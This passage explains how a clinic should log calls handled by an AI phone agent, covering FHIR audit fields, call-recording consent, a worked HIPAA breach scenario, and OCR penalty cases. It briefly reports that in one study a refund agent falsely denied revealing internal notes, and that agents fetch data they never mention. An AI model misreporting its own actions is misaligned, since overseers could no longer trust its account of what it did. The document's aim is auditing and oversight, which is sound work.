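The software gate between the model and the record system should write each audit entry, because it can record which check the caller passed and which data it released. It should store entries where neither the model nor ordinary staff can edit them. If an entry turns out to be wrong, staff should add a correction and leave the original in place.

A record needs separate fields for what the caller claimed and what the clinic established. "Caller: Ruth Adler" combines the two. If the entry instead reads "Caller said she was Ruth Adler; entered the code sent to the number on file", an investigator can ask who else might have had the code. The entry should name the facts the agent asked for and give the result, but it shouldn't contain the code or the answers, because someone who read the log could use them to pass the check.

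The audit entry should cite the legal ground the agent relied on. Naomi Adler holds a power of attorney, and Ruth also told the clinic that Naomi may hear about appointments. If the agent relied on Ruth's agreement, the entry should cite the agreement, since Ruth might withdraw it while the power of attorney stays in force.

An entry also has to distinguish the fields the software fetched from those the caller heard. Lee and colleagues found that agents can look up details they never mention.

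The audit trail should record which versions of the model, the prompt and the gate's rules were used in each call, so that a clinic that finds a fault can identify the affected calls. If one prompt caused the agent to read out addresses, a clinic without version numbers might have to treat every caller over several months as affected. The trail should also include refused calls, since a series of wrong answers across many charts may be the only sign of an attack.

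### An entry for a daughter who moves her mother's appointment

Naomi calls on Tuesday, March 30, 2027, because she can't drive Ruth to the clinic on Thursday. At her January check-in, Ruth agreed that Naomi could hear about appointments and bills and could move visits. The last column shows where each item would go in FHIR, the common format for health data. The element names come from release 4, which most US record systems use.

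| Field | Entry | Place in FHIR |
|---|---|---|
| Call | Call 48213, March 30, 2027, 9:14 to 9:19 a.m. | AuditEvent: period, recorded |
| Claimed identity and role | "Naomi Adler, the patient's daughter" | AuditEvent: agent, marked as requestor |
| Evidence and result | Code sent to the number staff enrolled for Naomi on January 12; correct on first attempt | AuditEvent: outcome, entity.detail |
| Record opened | Ruth Adler, record 0031877; name and birth date gave one match | AuditEvent: entity.what |
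| Legal ground | Section 164.510(b), patient's agreement of January 12, for disclosing the times; clinic policy 7, for moving the visit | AuditEvent: agent.policy, purposeOfEvent |
| Fields fetched | Date, time and place of next visit; open slots | AuditEvent: entity.detail |
| Fields the caller heard | The same; no diagnosis, visit type or notes | AuditEvent: entity.detail |
| Tool calls | Check code; find next visit; find open slots; move visit; send notice. All succeeded | One AuditEvent for each |
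| Change | Visit moved from April 1 to April 8, both 2 p.m. | Provenance: target, activity, entity |
| Software | Phone agent 4.2, with exact model version, prompt 31, gate rules 12 | Device, which AuditEvent and Provenance cite |
| Handover | None | A further agent in AuditEvent |
| Notice | Text to Ruth's own cell phone at 9:18, delivered | A separate AuditEvent |

The entry cites two grounds because HIPAA governs what the agent may tell Naomi but not who may reschedule a visit, which the clinic decides.

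FHIR divides the audit trail between two kinds of record. An AuditEvent records that something happened in a system, such as a login or a lookup. A Provenance record shows where a piece of data came from and who changed it. Naomi's call produces several AuditEvents, linked by the call number, and one Provenance record, attached to the new version of the appointment. The Provenance record can also show that Naomi acted on Ruth's behalf. If Naomi had only asked for the appointment time, the call would have needed no Provenance record because it would have changed nothing.

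Neither format has a dedicated field for the strength of an identity check or the version of a prompt. The clinic can record these in AuditEvent's general-purpose details, but the clinic and vendor must then agree on labels, or their systems can't search each other's logs. If the software links the caller to Naomi's existing entry in the record system, anyone reading the log will assume that Naomi called, even if the caller only claimed to be her. When the check fails, the software should store the name the caller gave as plain text and leave out the link.

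### Why a transcript isn't enough

A transcript shows the words the speech software recognized, but not which chart the agent opened, where it sent the verification code or what data it fetched but didn't mention. If the agent mishears a record number and opens a neighbor's chart, the transcript may look like an ordinary call about an appointment.

A model can also explain its own conduct, but the explanation is more generated text and may be false. In Baek and colleagues' test, for example, the refund agent falsely denied revealing internal notes. Such an explanation can suggest where to look, but it shouldn't be used for the "legal ground" field, which the gate can fill from the permission it checked.

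An audio recording is the only kind of evidence that lets Ruth listen and say that the voice isn't hers. This matters most when an impostor has passed the identity check, because every other field in the audit trail will look normal.

But recordings, like the detailed log, are PHI. They often contain details the caller didn't need to give, and a clinic that loses them may have to notify every patient whose information they contain. A clinic could keep audio for a few months and extend the period when a patient disputes a call. No study establishes the right length, and a short period will lose some evidence because patients may learn of an impostor late or never.

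State law may also require consent to record calls. Federal law lets one party to a call record it, but roughly a dozen states, including California, Florida, Pennsylvania and Washington, generally require everyone's consent. The stricter law can apply to a clinic in another state. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied California's law to calls that a brokerage recorded in Georgia. The usual solution is to announce the recording at the start of every call and offer callers who object another way to reach the clinic.

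A vendor that listens to calls can create a separate problem. In February 2025, a federal court in California let the callers in *Ambriz v. Google* pursue a claim that Google had used its call-center AI to eavesdrop on their calls to other companies. The court relied on the allegation that Google was able to use the calls for its own purposes. It didn't decide whether Google had broken the law, but a clinic has good reason to forbid such use in the vendor's contract and to mention the vendor in its announcement.

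### One wrong disclosure, from the call to the letter

On Monday, April 5, 2027, Daniel's friend phones the cancer clinic and pretends to be Ruth. The agent texts a code to Ruth's cell phone, and the friend phones Ruth and tricks her into reading it out. The agent then tells the friend that Ruth has an appointment on Thursday at two. On Thursday, April 8, Daniel is waiting at the entrance, and Ruth tells the receptionist.

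Under eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information*, a clinic discovers a breach on the first day that anyone in its workforce, including the receptionist, knows of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. The clinic should start counting on April 8, even if nobody reads the log until the following week. It must notify Ruth without unreasonable delay and within 60 calendar days, which end on June 7. The 60 days are an outer limit, so a clinic that finishes its investigation in April shouldn't wait until June.

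When staff investigate, the log shows a correct code and a release to the patient. But the call came from an unfamiliar number, Ruth remembers reading a code to a stranger, and she doesn't recognize the voice on the recording. Staff stop all phone disclosures about her, check whether anyone has changed her contact details and search for other calls from the same number.

HIPAA presumes that a disclosure it doesn't permit is a breach unless the clinic can show, through a risk assessment, a low probability that the information has been compromised. The assessment must consider at least four factors. The last column shows a case that might not be a breach, in which an agent leaves a reminder about a dental cleaning on another practice's voicemail.

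| Factor | Ruth's appointment | The dental reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the information | Her name and a visit that suggests cancer | A name and a routine cleaning |
| Who received it | A friend of the man she told the clinic not to speak to | A practice that HIPAA also binds |
| Whether they acquired it | Yes, and Daniel used it | One employee heard it |
| How far the clinic reduced the risk | It can move later visits but can't make him forget | The practice confirms that it deleted the message |

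Ruth's case is clearly a breach. The rule's three exclusions cover good-faith mistakes by staff, inadvertent disclosures between authorized colleagues, and disclosures to recipients who couldn't reasonably have retained the information. None of them covers a caller who heard a time and passed it on. A reasonable identity check isn't grounds for exclusion either. It may help the clinic avoid a penalty, but the clinic still has to notify Ruth.

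The clinic has the burden of proving either that it sent every required notice or that no breach occurred. If it decides not to notify a patient, it needs a written assessment and the log entries that support it.

The notice letter must say in plain language what happened and when, what kinds of information were involved, how Ruth can protect herself, what the clinic is doing about it and how to ask questions. Useful advice would include changing her portal password and never reading a code to someone who calls her.

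The rule calls for notice by first-class mail to the last known address, or by email if the patient has agreed to it. Ruth has moved, so a letter to the old address could reach Daniel. Staff should ask her on April 8 where to send the notice, and the envelope shouldn't name a cancer clinic. If a clinic lacks a usable address for fewer than ten patients, it can notify them by phone or other means. It can also phone as well as write if the information might be misused soon, such as when an estranged husband knows the time of the next visit.

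The clinic must also log the breach and report it to HHS within 60 days after the end of the calendar year of discovery, which means by February 29, 2028. For a breach affecting 500 or more people, it must notify HHS when it notifies the patients. If more than 500 residents of one state are affected, it must also notify prominent media there. A faulty prompt could affect that many people within days. The April 5 call now belongs in Ruth's accounting of disclosures, so staff need to correct its label.

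### How the clinic and the vendor divide the work

Suppose the agent's vendor had noticed on April 6 that calls from one number had concerned 40 patients, including Ruth. As a business associate, the vendor would have to tell the clinic without unreasonable delay and within 60 days, which means by June 5 at the latest. It would also have to identify the affected patients as far as possible and pass on whatever information the clinic needs for its letters. The clinic remains responsible for notifying patients, although a contract can have the vendor send the letters.

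The law of agency determines when the clinic's own 60 days begin. An "agent" in this law is a person or company that acts for another under its control. If the vendor is the clinic's agent, the clinic is deemed to know what the vendor knew on April 6. If the vendor is an independent contractor, the clinic's time may not start until the vendor reports, and the other 39 patients could wait up to 120 days after the vendor's discovery for notice. HHS looks mainly at whether the clinic has the right to control how the vendor does the work, so a clinic that can order changes to the prompt at any time may find it harder to argue that the vendor is independent.

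The AI agent can't discover a breach in this legal sense, because the rule refers to what a person knows. An automated alert that nobody opens could still start the notification period if reasonable diligence would have included reading it.

The vendor's contract should require it to report suspected wrong disclosures within a few days, hand over complete audit trail entries on request, and keep those entries available after the contract ends. The same requirements should apply to the company that hosts the model, which may hold the only copy of some prompts and responses.

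Both the clinic and the vendor can face penalties. The clinic is liable for releasing PHI to the wrong person and for failing to notify patients, and it can also be liable for violations by a vendor that is legally its agent. The vendor is directly liable for the security of its systems and for failing to report a breach to the clinic. The National Law Review reports that OCR has settled cases with vendors, including the ambulance billing company Comstar. OCR's settlement with the software company MMG Fusion required it to hand over its breach risk assessment of a December 2020 incident, according to JD Supra's *HIPAA Business Associate Settles with HHS OCR Following Alleged PHI Breach*.

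### Penalties for not reading the logs

BayCare Health System in Florida paid $800,000 in May 2025 in a case that began with a patient's complaint. A stranger had contacted her with photographs of her printed records and a video of someone scrolling through them on a screen. HHS (2025) found that the login used to view her records belonged to a former employee of a physician's practice that had access to BayCare's records. Failure to review system activity regularly was one of three potential violations. A log could identify the login in that case, but not the person who used it. Similarly, an AI agent's log can show that someone read out the correct code without showing who it was.

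In December 2024 OCR fined the eyeglass company Warby Parker $1.5 million. Intruders had logged in to customers' accounts with passwords stolen from other websites, so their logins appeared to come from customers. According to HHS, the company had no procedures for regularly reviewing logs, had not properly analyzed its risks and had not done enough to reduce them.

In the largest of these cases, Memorial Healthcare System in Florida paid $5.5 million in 2017 after someone used the login of a former employee at an affiliated doctor's office undetected for about a year. OCR also found other failures in all three cases, so the amounts don't show how much of each payment was for failing to review logs. None of the cases involved an AI agent or an impostor on the phone.

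Failing to notify patients can lead to a settlement too. Shumaker's *HIPAA Enforcement Risks and Mitigation Strategies* describes Cadia Healthcare Facilities, which posted 150 patients' stories online without valid authorization and didn't send them breach notices.

Most complaints end without a payment. In its 2024 report to Congress, HHS counted 28,228 resolved complaints, nine of which ended in settlements or penalties totaling $1,180,781. That total excludes investigations that OCR opened for other reasons, such as a breach report.

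Recent cases have focused on risk analysis, the written assessment of where an organization's electronic PHI is vulnerable. Healthcare Innovation's *In Breach Settlements, OCR Continues to Call Out Weak Risk Analyses* reported in July 2026 that the retailer Spencer Gifts' health plan had paid $450,000 in the 14th such case. A clinic that adds a phone agent should therefore update its risk analysis to include the agent's account, its recordings and every company that keeps a copy of its logs.
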